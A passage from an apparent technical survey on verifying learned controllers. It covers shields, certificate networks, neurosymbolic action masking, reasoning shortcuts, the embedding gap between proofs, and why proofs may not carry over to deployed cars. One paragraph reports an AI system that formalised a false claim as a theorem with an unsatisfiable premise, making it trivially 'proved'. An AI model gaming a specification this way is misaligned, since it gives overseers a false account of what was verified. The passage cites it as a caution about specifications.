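The delivery robot from the section on model checking gives a small example. Suppose V is 0.025 in the corridor, 0.22 in the doorway, 0 at the goal and 1 for a crash. From the corridor, the robot enters the doorway with probability 0.1, so the expected next value is 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022, which is below 0.025. When it backs out of the doorway, it crashes with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to the corridor, so the expected next value is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.22, equal to the doorway's value. The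 probability of a crash from the corridor is therefore at most 2.5 per cent. The exact figure is 2.2 per cent, but finding it required solving equations for all the states together.

### Certificates that are neural networks

Engineers train a certificate network on sampled states, so they still have to prove that its conditions hold at all the others. For a barrier function, a verifier searches for a state x with

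h(x) ≥ 0 and h(f(x, π(x))) < 0

where f is the environment model and π the policy. The query contains the certificate twice and the policy once, with the physics between them. The verifier also has to check the conditions on initial and unsafe states, which involve only the certificate.

If a shield enforces the barrier at run time, the verifier doesn't need to consider the policy. It must instead prove that every state with h(x) ≥ 0 has at least one action that keeps h from becoming negative. Network verifiers usually handle simpler statements than "for every state there is an action", but with a few discrete actions they can check each one. A supermartingale requires a bound on the network's average output over all random outcomes. One way to get it is to divide the outcomes into small ranges and use the highest output in each.

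The certificate networks that α,β-CROWN handled in the 2025 competition had at most 4,000 parameters, far fewer than the policies that most need a guard. Marzari and colleagues note that some newer types of certificate provide high confidence instead of a worst-case guarantee.

### Action masks with learned symbols

All these guards need inputs with a known meaning, such as a distance or a water level. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) instead trains a network to infer the symbols from raw input while the agent learns its task. People still write the rules. In a Sudoku puzzle made of images of handwritten digits, one rule is that the agent may enter a 1 in a cell only if its row and column contain no 1.

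The method, NSAM, uses a circuit that assigns a probability to every possible description of the board. By construction, it gives zero probability to descriptions that break the domain's constraints, such as a cell that contains both a 1 and a 2. A neural network looks at the image and sets the circuit's remaining probabilities. NSAM then takes the most probable description m and masks the policy's choices:

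π⁺(a) = π(a)·C(a, m) / Σ π(b)·C(b, m)

The sum runs over all actions b. C(a, m) is 1 if m satisfies the rule for action a and 0 otherwise, so forbidden actions get zero probability. The network that sets the probabilities learns only from whether each move broke a constraint. The agent may therefore have to break rules to learn what the symbols look like, which is harmless in Sudoku but not in a car.

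Han and colleagues tested NSAM on 16 puzzle tasks. The largest image puzzle uses images of 140 by 140 pixels and has 125 actions, 125 symbolic statements and 782 constraint clauses. On the tasks without images, the policy has three layers of 64 neurons and the network that sets the probabilities has three layers of 128. The table shows the share of training episodes with at least one violation. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no masks, and PLPG learns masks that reduce the probability of an unsafe action without excluding it.

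| Task | PPO | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Ten queens on a chessboard | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Graph colouring, fourth graph | 100% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
| Image Sudoku, 2 × 2 | 60.0% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Image Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

NSAM had the fewest violations on all 16 tasks, and no other method achieved a higher reward on any of them. PPO was at a disadvantage because it never received the rules.

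Han and colleagues write that the agent can formally verify whether an action's rule holds in the inferred description, but this doesn't guarantee that the rule holds on the actual board. The circuit excludes contradictory descriptions but not consistent mistakes, such as reading a 1 as a 7, and a mask based on such a mistake can permit an illegal move. With violation rates of 0.1 to 6.1 per cent, the method does not formally guarantee safety. Compiling the circuit can also take a lot of computation, because its size grows exponentially with the number of statements and constraints, but it is compiled only once, before training.

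### Contracts and monitors around foundation models

Zheng and colleagues want to build similar guards around foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many uses. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. They believe that a general-purpose model should not have to be verified before a machine that uses it is deployed. The model may propose actions, but separate checks should determine whether the machine executes them.

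They propose giving each component a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it should deliver. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the obstacle, and its contract specifies an error of at most 3 metres in daylight with a clean lens. The braking shield can then add 3 metres to the distance it requires and allow acceleration only if the network reports at least 57.35 metres. If a monitor detects darkness, the assumption no longer holds, so the estimator should report "unknown" and the backup controller can take over. If engineers updated the estimator, they would need to recheck its contract but not the shield.

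Zheng and colleagues want the contracts at the interfaces between components to specify units, coordinate systems, how long a value stays valid, and how uncertain it is. Monitors would then check the contracts' assumptions during operation. A monitor can also measure how close the system is to a violation, for example with signal temporal logic, which extends LTL to continuous signals. Manganaris and colleagues describe its robustness score, the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. For "always h ≥ 0", the score is the lowest value that h reaches. Zheng and colleagues caution that some properties cannot be monitored because they depend on hidden states or future events.

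A contract needs evidence, and for a neural distance estimator that evidence will probably be statistical. If the 3-metre bound holds for 99.9 per cent of decisions, a car that makes two decisions per second will exceed it about seven times an hour on average. Most of these errors will be harmless, but the proof about the shield doesn't cover any of them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds chosen through testing are not formal guarantees, and they list as an unsolved problem how to combine proofs, statistics and test results into one claim about the whole system.

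### Larger domains and incomplete observations

Marzari and colleagues object that shielding has mostly worked in small, discrete problems. One reply is that a shield's size depends on the abstraction, not on the whole task. The tank's game would still have 602 states even if the heater were far more complicated. This reply is less helpful for a crowded street, where the abstraction has to include every pedestrian because each one matters for safety.

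*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) offers a shield for continuous states that works with any learning algorithm. The method starts with a safe set and enlarges it as data arrive. It uses some of the data to propose a larger set, and adopts that set only if a test on separate data certifies it. But the method represents the set on a grid of points, which becomes impractical with many variables, as it does in model checking.

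Another objection is that a shield can't be more reliable than its sensors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly answers this with shields that act on a monitor's observations instead of the full state. The environment's probabilities may also vary within given limits, as if an adversary chose them. The paper calls a shield non-blocking if it permits at least one choice at the start and after every permitted choice, whatever the adversary does. It proves that every non-blocking shield is realizable. Such a shield can handle states that the monitor can't tell apart, but not a detector that misses an obstacle in a way the model doesn't include.

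### Shields that block too much

Almost every action in traffic carries some risk, so a shield that blocks all risky actions may leave a car unable to drive. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields that keep the probability of reaching a bad state below a limit.

An existing approach, the δ-shield, blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a chosen factor. But several acceptable increases can add up. In one of Heck and colleagues' examples, the safest policy has a 10 per cent risk. Taking either of two successive actions would raise the risk to 19 per cent if the agent otherwise followed the safest policy. With a limit of 20 per cent, either action alone is acceptable, but an agent that takes both has a risk of 27.1 per cent.

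Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee a limit between 0 and 100 per cent on the probability of failure in every environment while also leaving every safe policy alone. In their proof, an agent enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always leads to failure, and the limit is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent tries to take the bad action in room 1, the shield can't determine what it would have done in room 2. Blocking the action in either room would interfere with a safe policy, but allowing it in both lets through the policy that always fails.

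An *optimistic* shield counts only the extra risk along the path the agent has taken. In either room, the bad action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield allows it in both and fails to guarantee safety. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the room the agent didn't enter, so it blocks the bad action in both. This is safe, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments the pessimistic shield allowed only the actions a classical shield allows.

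Their better alternative builds a shield from records of what the agent tries to do. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. For each recorded choice, it computes the worst risk that any policy could cause if the shield allowed that choice too, and adds the choice only if the risk stays within the limit. In the example, the shield would allow the bad action in one room but not the other. It can also learn during operation, but only between episodes. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it mid-episode can let unsafe policies through.

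In the experiments, these shields blocked significantly fewer actions than the other safe shields. They still need a correct model of the environment's probabilities, and they may need a very large number of recorded choices. The order of the records also matters, because a useless risky action early on can use up the permitted risk and make the shield block a useful one later.

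## Whether a symbolic component makes the system easier to verify

Every guard described so far needs symbols, such as a distance, a water level or a digit. Supporters of neurosymbolic systems see these symbols as the main reason to expect easier verification. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to formalise, while pixels and neural activations are exact but mean nothing to the person writing the specification. A description of the scene as objects and relations lies between the two. Engineers can state rules about it and verify perception, planning and control separately, instead of having to prove the whole system correct in one step. The article is a research agenda and reports no experiments. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) also concludes that symbolic approaches to assurance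 will remain essential, although it lists scalability as an open challenge.

The opposing argument is that a symbolic component makes verification harder, because the verifier still has to analyze the network and must also reason through the logic and combine the two results. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) study models in which a network predicts attributes and a circuit derives the answer from them. They note that attackers can still exploit the network, which remains a black box. Even *NeuroStrata*, which proposes symbolic components to make autonomous machines easier to test and verify, lists verification among the remaining challenges.

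### Turning the driving rule into arithmetic

The car with two networks and a rule illustrates the second problem. Its networks output the probabilities b of braking, c of a car in front and r of a red light. Manginas and colleagues therefore verify the probability that the rule holds. They define it by *weighted model counting*, which sums the probabilities of all combinations of symbols that satisfy the rule, treating the symbols as independent.

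If braking and accelerating are a single choice, five of the eight combinations satisfy the rule. In four of them the car brakes, and their probabilities add up to b. In the fifth it accelerates and the detector reports nothing. The rule therefore holds with probability

P = b + (1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − r)

With b = 0.7, c = 0.8 and r = 0.6, this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.724.

Listing the combinations becomes impractical for large rules. *Knowledge compilation* avoids this by converting the rule once into a circuit. The compiler first rearranges the rule so that two alternatives joined by "or" can never both be true. In this example, the alternatives are "brake" and "accelerate, with no car and no red light". The compiler then replaces "and" with multiplication, "or" with addition, and "not x" with 1 − x. Without the rearrangement, "red light or car in front" would become 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which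 is not a probability. Computing P then takes a single pass through the circuit, though the circuit can be exponentially larger than the rule.

The circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, which network verifiers can already handle. Manginas and colleagues attach it to the outputs of the two networks and save the result in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. The verifier then receives one calculation from the pixels to P, so nobody has to combine a proof about the networks with a proof about the rule.

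### Why the exact calculation is hard

Suppose bound propagation has shown that, for every slightly altered version of an image, b lies between 0.6 and 0.8, c between 0.7 and 0.9, and r between 0.5 and 0.7. P rises with b and falls with c and r, so the exact range for these inputs is

lowest: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.612

highest: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.83

The circuit in Manginas and colleagues' paper has separate inputs for braking and accelerating. A verifier that bounds these inputs separately allows any probability of accelerating between 0.2 and 0.4, whatever b is. It may then combine a 0.6 probability of braking with a 0.2 probability of accelerating, although the two must add up to 1. The resulting range of 0.606 to 0.86 is sound but wider.

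The difference doesn't matter here, but it can decide whether a proof succeeds. Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if P stays above 0.5. If b lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and neither c nor r exceeds 0.5, P is at least 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, so the image is robust. With separate bounds, the verifier gets a minimum of only 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, so the result is inconclusive.

For the driving rule, we can easily see which end of each range gives the lowest P. This may be harder in a larger circuit, where a symbol can increase the result through one branch and reduce it through another. The result changes linearly with each input while the others stay fixed, so its lowest and highest values occur at corners, where every input is at one end of its range. But n inputs have 2ⁿ corners, and the value at each corner is a weighted model count.

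Manginas and colleagues conclude that the exact verification problem is NP^#P-hard. An NP^#P problem is a search in which checking a single candidate may require counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Verifying the networks alone is NP-hard, so adding probabilistic logic appears to make the worst case harder. Compiling the rule beforehand moves the counting into a single calculation, but finding the exact range for each image remains NP-hard.

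The published version of the paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), makes the claim more precise by proving that a yes-or-no version of the core problem is NP^PP-complete, where PP roughly covers questions about whether most possibilities satisfy a condition. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, but no harder. According to *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, the class also includes finding the most probable explanation of some evidence and certain planning problems under uncertainty. Researchers often solve such problems approximately, so the result is more a reason to accept approximate verification than to abandon verification.

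### What the approximation costs

Manginas and colleagues tested this trade-off on a task in which a network reads images of handwritten digits and a circuit computes the probability of each possible sum. Adding digits enlarges the circuit but doesn't change the network. Two digits can add up to 17 in two ways, and five digits can in 4,335. The network supplies ten probabilities per image, so five images produce 50 inputs to the circuit and 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵.

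The researchers compared two methods. The first used interval bounds from the pixels to the sum. The second used the same bounds for the network, but used Gurobi, an optimisation program, to find the circuit's exact minimum and maximum. The table shows the share of test cases that each method proved robust when every pixel could change by up to 0.001.

| Digits added | Exact step for the circuit | Bounds throughout |
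|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The approximation lost almost nothing up to four digits and 1.6 percentage points at five. It also scaled far better. With changes of up to 0.01 and five or six digits, the exact method finished no cases in 72 hours, even though Gurobi could use up to 1,024 threads. The approximate method finished every experiment on one thread.

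Both methods proved fewer cases as the number of digits grew. The main reason is probably the larger number of images that the network might misclassify, rather than the logic. If each digit passed independently with a probability of 95.2 per cent, two digits would both pass in 90.6 per cent of cases and all five in about 78 per cent, which is very close to the exact method's results.

Manginas and colleagues also ran the SMT-based verifier Marabou on the digit network alone, because Marabou did not support all the operations in the full system. It took 314 seconds per image on average. This shows how slow exact network verification can be, but provides little evidence about symbolic components, since the test included none.

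The driving experiment had the opposite proportions, with a tiny circuit and two six-layer networks that each receive 230,400 numbers per image. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image. The share of test images proven robust depended heavily on how much each pixel could change:

| Largest change per pixel | Proven robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
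| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Even the largest change in the table is only a quarter of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image (about 0.004 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual), so the successful proofs cover little beyond the original image. A failed proof doesn't mean the car would misbehave, because interval bounds become loose in deep networks. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounds and training methods that make networks easier to verify.

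Using exact extremes for the driving circuit gave nearly identical results, so the symbolic component was not the obstacle. Another response is to make the network itself more like logic. In *Logic gate neural networks are good for verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) study learned networks that use Boolean gates in place of multiplications. They encode such a network as a logical formula and use a solver to check its *global* robustness, which covers all inputs rather than only those near a chosen image. The gates may make the calculation easier, but none represents a pedestrian or a red light, so they don't help an engineer write the specification.

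### Satisfying the rule by probability

A value of P above 0.5 also doesn't guarantee that the car follows the rule. Suppose b = 0.45, c = 0.55 and r = 0. Then P = 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.70, and the image passes. But if the car acts on the more probable answer from each network, the detector reports a car in front and the selector accelerates, which breaks the rule.

The probabilities measure how likely the rule is to hold if the car draws each answer at random. A car that always takes the likelier answer needs a different property, that b is above 0.5 whenever c or r is at least 0.5. Engineers can state this property directly about the two networks, without the circuit. The probabilistic version is more useful when later components use the probabilities themselves, as a planner that weighs risks might.

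### When the detector is wrong

The same formula reflects the grounding problem from the first section. If the detector misses a stopped car and sees no red light, then c = 0, r = 0 and

P = b + (1 − b) × 1 × 1 = 1

for every value of b, even b = 0, when the car accelerates.

The detector's mistake even raises the probability that the rule holds. With b = 0.2, c = 0.9 and r = 0, that probability is only 0.28, but it rises to 1 if a worse detector sets c to 0. An engineer who trained both networks only to maximise P could therefore end up with a detector that never reports anything. Manginas and colleagues avoided this by training the detector on labelled video frames, so a report of a stopped car had to match the label.

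Some verifiers use a neural network to define terms in the specification. *Neurosymbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) calls these "specification networks" and checks the resulting properties with Marabou, using networks trained on German traffic signs and handwritten digits. An engineer could require a car to slow down for every image that a second network recognises as a stop sign. Nobody could write this property in terms of pixels, which strengthens the case for a symbolic component. However, the proof covers only the images that the second network recognises as stop signs, and these may not be the images that actually show one.

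### Reasoning shortcuts

A detector can fail more subtly when engineers train it without labels for the symbols, which is common because labelling every object in every image is expensive. The training data then contain only images and correct final answers, and the network has to learn the symbols from these alone. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem as a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the model gives correct answers that comply with the rules, but its symbols have the wrong meanings.

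They illustrate it with a simplified task based on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images labelled with the correct driving decision. The rule is that the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Suppose the network learns to report "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. The table compares its decisions in a normal car with those in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

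| On the road | Network's report | Normal car, decision | Ambulance, decision | Ambulance, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |

If the network swaps the symbols "pedestrian" and "red light", a normal car still makes the right decision in all four combinations of the two, because it stops for either. Neither more training images nor a test of its driving would reveal the swap. An ambulance that is allowed to run red lights would make the wrong decision in two of the four, and would drive at pedestrians when there is no red light. A verifier wouldn't reveal the swap either. It could prove that the ambulance always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but that symbol now means a red light.

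Marconato and colleagues give a general reason for this. Suppose f maps images to symbols and β maps symbols to answers. Training only compares β(f(x)) with the correct answer for each image x. If β(c) = β(c′) for two different sets of symbols c and c′, f can return either one without changing the training error. Even unlimited, noiseless data wouldn't rule out the wrong one, as long as the network is flexible enough to learn both.

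Shortcuts also occur in practice. Marconato and colleagues cite nine works that found them in models trained under standard conditions. They also cite experiments from 2023 in which models that learned a series of tasks struggled because symbols from earlier tasks had the wrong meanings. They don't regard shortcuts as a problem if users only need accurate answers under the original rules and conditions, but verification, explanation and reuse require more than that.

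### Fixing the meanings

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols in at least some training images. A few labelled images that show a pedestrian but no red light would expose the swap in the table. Labels help less with mistakes that occur only in rare scenes, because the labelled images may not include those scenes.

Better-chosen examples can also fix the meanings. Suppose a network learns digits only from two sums: images of 4 and 5 add up to 9, and images of 3 and 2 add up to 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. There are 60 readings of the four digits that fit both sums, and only one is correct. Adding an example where two images of 2 add up to 4 fixes the reading of 2, and therefore of 3. Another example where 4 and 3 add up to 7 fixes the readings of 4 and 5.

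No such examples exist for the normal car, because its rule treats pedestrians and red lights identically. Training the network on a second task can separate the two. If the network also has to choose correct actions for the ambulance, swapping the symbols causes errors in half the rows of the table. Han and colleagues' Sudoku agent probably benefits from a similar effect, because a misread digit leads it to allow illegal moves, which show up in the feedback.

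Marconato and colleagues list many other remedies. One adds a training objective that requires the symbols to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, which discourages the network from merging different objects into one symbol. Another trains an ensemble of models, whose disagreements can reveal which symbols are ambiguous. This may not correct the symbols, but engineers can then avoid relying on the ambiguous ones in a specification. Marconato and colleagues still consider it an open problem to find effective remedies that don't require many labels.

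### The gap between two proofs

The symbolic part may instead be an ordinary program with loops and stored values, which a small circuit can't represent. Engineers usually verify such programs with an interactive theorem prover such as Coq, but these provers handle networks poorly. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) report in *Vehicle* that the largest network anyone has verified entirely inside such a prover has a few hundred neurons. Network verifiers handle much larger networks but can't reason about general programs.

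Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three steps:

1. The program is safe with any controller that meets a condition Φ, stated in meaningful units such as metres.
2. If a network meets a condition Ξ on its raw inputs and outputs, it also meets Φ once the program has converted those values to and from the meaningful units.
3. The trained network meets Ξ.

A theorem prover suits the first step and a network verifier suits the third, but there is no practical method for the second. This lack is called the *embedding gap*. Engineers often bridge it informally. They write the specification separately for training, for the verifier and for the prover, and judge by eye that all three versions mean the same thing.

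Their example is a car on a straight road that extends 3 metres to either side of the centre. A crosswind pushes it sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. The controller, a network with three layers, receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change u in the car's sideways velocity. Condition Φ is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

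|u + 2x − y| < 1.25

This condition keeps the car on the road for any number of steps. Working through the equations of motion, the next position equals the change in wind, plus the previous sensor error, minus twice the current sensor error, plus the quantity u + 2x − y. Its distance from the centre is therefore less than

1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3

The next reading is then also within 3.25 of the centre, so the argument repeats. Daggitt and colleagues prove this in Agda, another interactive theorem prover. The proof depends only on whether the controller meets Φ, not on how it works.

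The network itself receives different numbers, because the program first converts each reading by adding 4 and dividing by 8. In these units, the readings lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the verifier has to show that the network can never produce

u + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25 or u + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

where x₀ and x₁ are the converted readings. An expert on cars could check the condition in metres but would struggle to recognise this one. Suppose an engineer later changed the conversion and forgot to update the verifier's version. Both tools could still report success, although their results would no longer fit together.

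Vehicle, a tool from Daggitt and colleagues, lets the engineer write the condition once, in metres. It generates a training objective, the two queries for Marabou and the corresponding statement in Agda. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. Daggitt and colleagues believe theirs is the first modular proof of a complete neurosymbolic program to use both kinds of tool.

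The combined proof still requires trust in several components. Agda accepts Marabou's result without checking it, though Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace the hashes with proof certificates that Agda can check. They have proved that the translations into training objectives and verifier queries are correct, but have not yet proved this for the translation into Agda. Vehicle can't verify anything that Marabou can't, so it accepts only linear constraints and rejects properties that mix "for all" with "there exists". Daggitt and colleagues call their car a "toy scenario" and say the approach is hard to apply to images or language, where correct behaviour has no clear definition.

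### When each side is right

None of these experiments compares systems with and without a symbolic component on the same task. Manginas and colleagues compared verifiers on one design, and Daggitt and colleagues verified a single controller. A direct test would train two agents for the same task, one with a symbolic component and one without, and measure how often and how quickly a verifier could prove or disprove the same property for each.

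Existing results suggest that a symbolic component should help most when its symbols are sensor readings with a stated error, its program is simple enough for a person to write a proof, and the condition on the network concerns a single decision. The crosswind car meets all three conditions. Its symbolic proof extends the condition on the network to journeys of any length, which would be much harder with a network verifier alone. Probabilistic rules can also help when they compile into a small circuit, as the driving rule does, because evaluating them then adds very little computation.

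The sceptics have the stronger case when a network's inputs already have clear meanings and the property concerns one decision. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks receive distances, angles and speeds, and existing tools settle all their benchmark properties without a separate symbolic component. Adding one would create more to verify without making the specification clearer. The sceptics are also right about large circuits if the proof requires exact probabilities, as the digit experiment shows. They are right, too, about symbols that a network has learned only from final answers, where a symbolic component can make the proof both easier and misleading.

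A symbolic component makes only part of verifying a camera-driven city car easier. Engineers need a symbol for pedestrians to write the rule that the car must stop for them, and they can then verify that rule fairly easily. But they still need labelled images and tests on real roads to establish that the symbol corresponds to actual pedestrians.

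## Whether a proof about a model holds for the deployed system

Suppose the engineers of a city car have labelled their images, and a verifier has proved that the car stops for pedestrians. The proof relates three mathematical objects: a specification φ, an environment model M and a policy π. On the street, the car has to meet the real requirement φ* in the real environment M* with the installed policy π*. A safety proof carries over if

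- every run that satisfies φ also satisfies φ*
- M allows everything that can happen in M*, for as long as the car is in use
- π* chooses the same actions as π

Nobody can prove the first two conditions, because the real requirement and the real street are not mathematical objects. Engineers can only collect evidence that these conditions hold, which is called validation.

People disagree about how much this weakens the case for proofs. Zheng and colleagues treat it as an engineering task. They write that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when it is connected to the system's requirements and to assumptions about its environment, and they want to use contracts and monitors to do this. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal methods but trusts their results less. He argues that a person can check a bug report, but a claim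 of verification depends on definitions and models that are hard to check, and one mistake in them can invalidate the proof.

### Four ways for a correct proof to fail

**A wrong specification.** Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI system that had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system wrote a theorem in which x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and the theorem holds trivially. Similarly, a car whose detector reaches only 30 metres always satisfies the rule "Brake if the detector reports a hazard more than 300 metres away", because the detector never reports one.

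A specification may also leave something out. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports that an encryption library from another firm, Cryspen, lacked a check that the published standard requires. Symbolic Software works in the same field as Cryspen, but anyone can test the claim by comparing the code with the standard. Verification can miss such a defect if the specification omits the check or if the proof covers a different part of the library.

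**A wrong environment model.** Tolmach and Klaus mention an AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The model kept old votes that the real program overwrites, so a correct proof about the model might not apply to the program. Models of a physical environment also depend on numbers estimated from limited data. For example, the engineers of the delivery robot in the section on model checking might have chosen the 10 per cent chance of ending up in the doorway because this happened in 10 of 100 observed runs. The true chance could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent. Even if every other number is exact, the probability of a crash is then between about 1 and 4 per cent, so the proof that it stays below 3 per cent may not hold in the real corridor.

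**Changed conditions.** The first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996 with guidance software from Ariane 4. Engineers had left one number conversion unprotected because they reasoned that the value would stay small enough. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, the value became too large, and the rocket was lost less than a minute after launch.

The verified policy may differ from the deployed one. The database benchmark described earlier replaces the original tree of networks with a single network, so a proof about that network does not verify the original system. Engineers unintentionally create the same mismatch when they retrain a verified policy or compress it by storing its weights with fewer digits.

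If the policy runs on someone else's computer, the user may not know which policy it is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. An evaluator could use the tool to confirm that the model in service is the one it tested. The proof identifies the model but doesn't show that the reply was safe. The overhead is about 72 times per graphics processor, and checking a reply of about a thousand tokens takes 17 seconds. That may suit an audit after the event, but it is too slow for a car that makes its next decision in half a second.

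### Turning a traffic rule into logic

Traffic law looks like an easy source of specifications, because somebody has already written the rules down. Karimi and Duggirala (2020), in *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, translated part of California's driver handbook, covering junctions without stop or yield signs. They rewrote each sentence as a condition on two vehicles, defined the terms in it, and entered the result as a logic program of about 150 lines. The rule about the vehicle on your right became

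mustYield(V₁, V₂) ⇔ at(V₁) ∧ at(V₂) ∧ sameTime(V₁, V₂) ∧ rightOf(V₂, V₁)

where "at" means that the vehicle has arrived at the junction but not yet entered it.

The logical form follows the sentence closely. The terms were more difficult, because the handbook doesn't define most of them precisely, and Karimi and Duggirala had to choose:

- *On the right* means that the other road lies between 30 and 150 degrees away, measured counterclockwise. At one junction in Sacramento, two different roads are therefore on the right of a third.
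- *Arriving* means touching a box in front of the junction, which is 4 metres long in their example.
- *At the same time* means in the same time step, and the engineer sets the length of a step.
- *Yield* means stopping until the other vehicle has entered the junction. Elsewhere the handbook uses the word for slowing down, for moving out of the passing lane and for backing up on a steep road.

These choices can change which car goes first. With half-second steps, cars that arrive after 0.49 and 0.51 seconds fall in different steps, so the earlier one has priority. Cars that arrive after 0.51 and 0.99 seconds fall in the same step, so the one on the right has priority, even if it arrived second.

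The rules also override one another. At a T-junction, traffic on the main road goes first, even if the side road is on its right. An engineer who translated the handbook one sentence at a time would get a contradiction. Karimi and Duggirala conclude that each type of junction needs its own formalisation, and they completed a few rules for two types.

Expressing the rules in logic can reveal consequences that a reader of the handbook might miss. If four cars reach a crossroads in the same time step, one from each side, each has another on its right. Human drivers usually settle such cases with a wave, but the formulas require all four cars to wait and never allow any of them to go. Karimi and Duggirala define a violation as entering the junction when the rules require the car to stop. Four cars that never move commit no violation, so a proof of compliance would succeed.

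The formalisation also assumes that every vehicle follows its turn signal and that none reverses inside the junction. Both assumptions hold for the automatic vehicles in CARLA, the driving simulator that Karimi and Duggirala used, but human drivers may break either. The simulator's game engine computes the geometry, such as whether two paths overlap, so a proof about the logic program would take that geometry as given. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) finds that earlier formalisations left out the spatial aspects of traffic rules.

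Karimi and Duggirala judged their controller by watching simulated traffic, which flowed more realistically than under CARLA's own one-car-at-a-time rule. They propose a stricter test that counts how often the formulas require a stop where the handbook was not meant to, and how often they omit one where it was. But only legislators, courts, police and traffic engineers can determine what the handbook was meant to require. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys many similar projects, including translations of German traffic law into temporal logic. The same question arises in these projects, because a more expressive logic lets an engineer state a definition of "safe distance" but does not settle which definition a court would accept.

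### What failure-free driving can establish

The obvious alternative is to test the finished system on real roads, where the specification, the environment and the policy are all the real ones. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a failure-free record would be surprising, so engineers can rule out such a p with 95 per cent confidence. The boundary is where

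(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 failure-free trials, the failure rate is probably at most one in a thousand.

To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one car about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take 34 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

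Even these figures assume that nothing changes. If the company retrains the policy every two weeks, the same fleet collects 3.36 million hours on each version, which is only enough to show that the failure rate is below about 900 times the target. Engineers can carry evidence over from the previous version only if they have a reason to believe that the new one is no worse. The hours also have to be independent and typical of later use. A thousand drives along one sunny road would not meet either condition.

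### Searching for failures in a simulator

Simulators offer more hours, but ordinary simulation would spend nearly all of them on uneventful driving. *Adaptive stress testing* turns the search for failures into a reinforcement learning problem. A second agent controls the surroundings, including the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the sensors. It earns a reward for causing a collision, a smaller penalty for a near miss than for a wide one, and more reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones. In effect, it looks for the sequence x₁, …, x_T that ends in a failure and has the highest value of

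Σ log p(xₜ)

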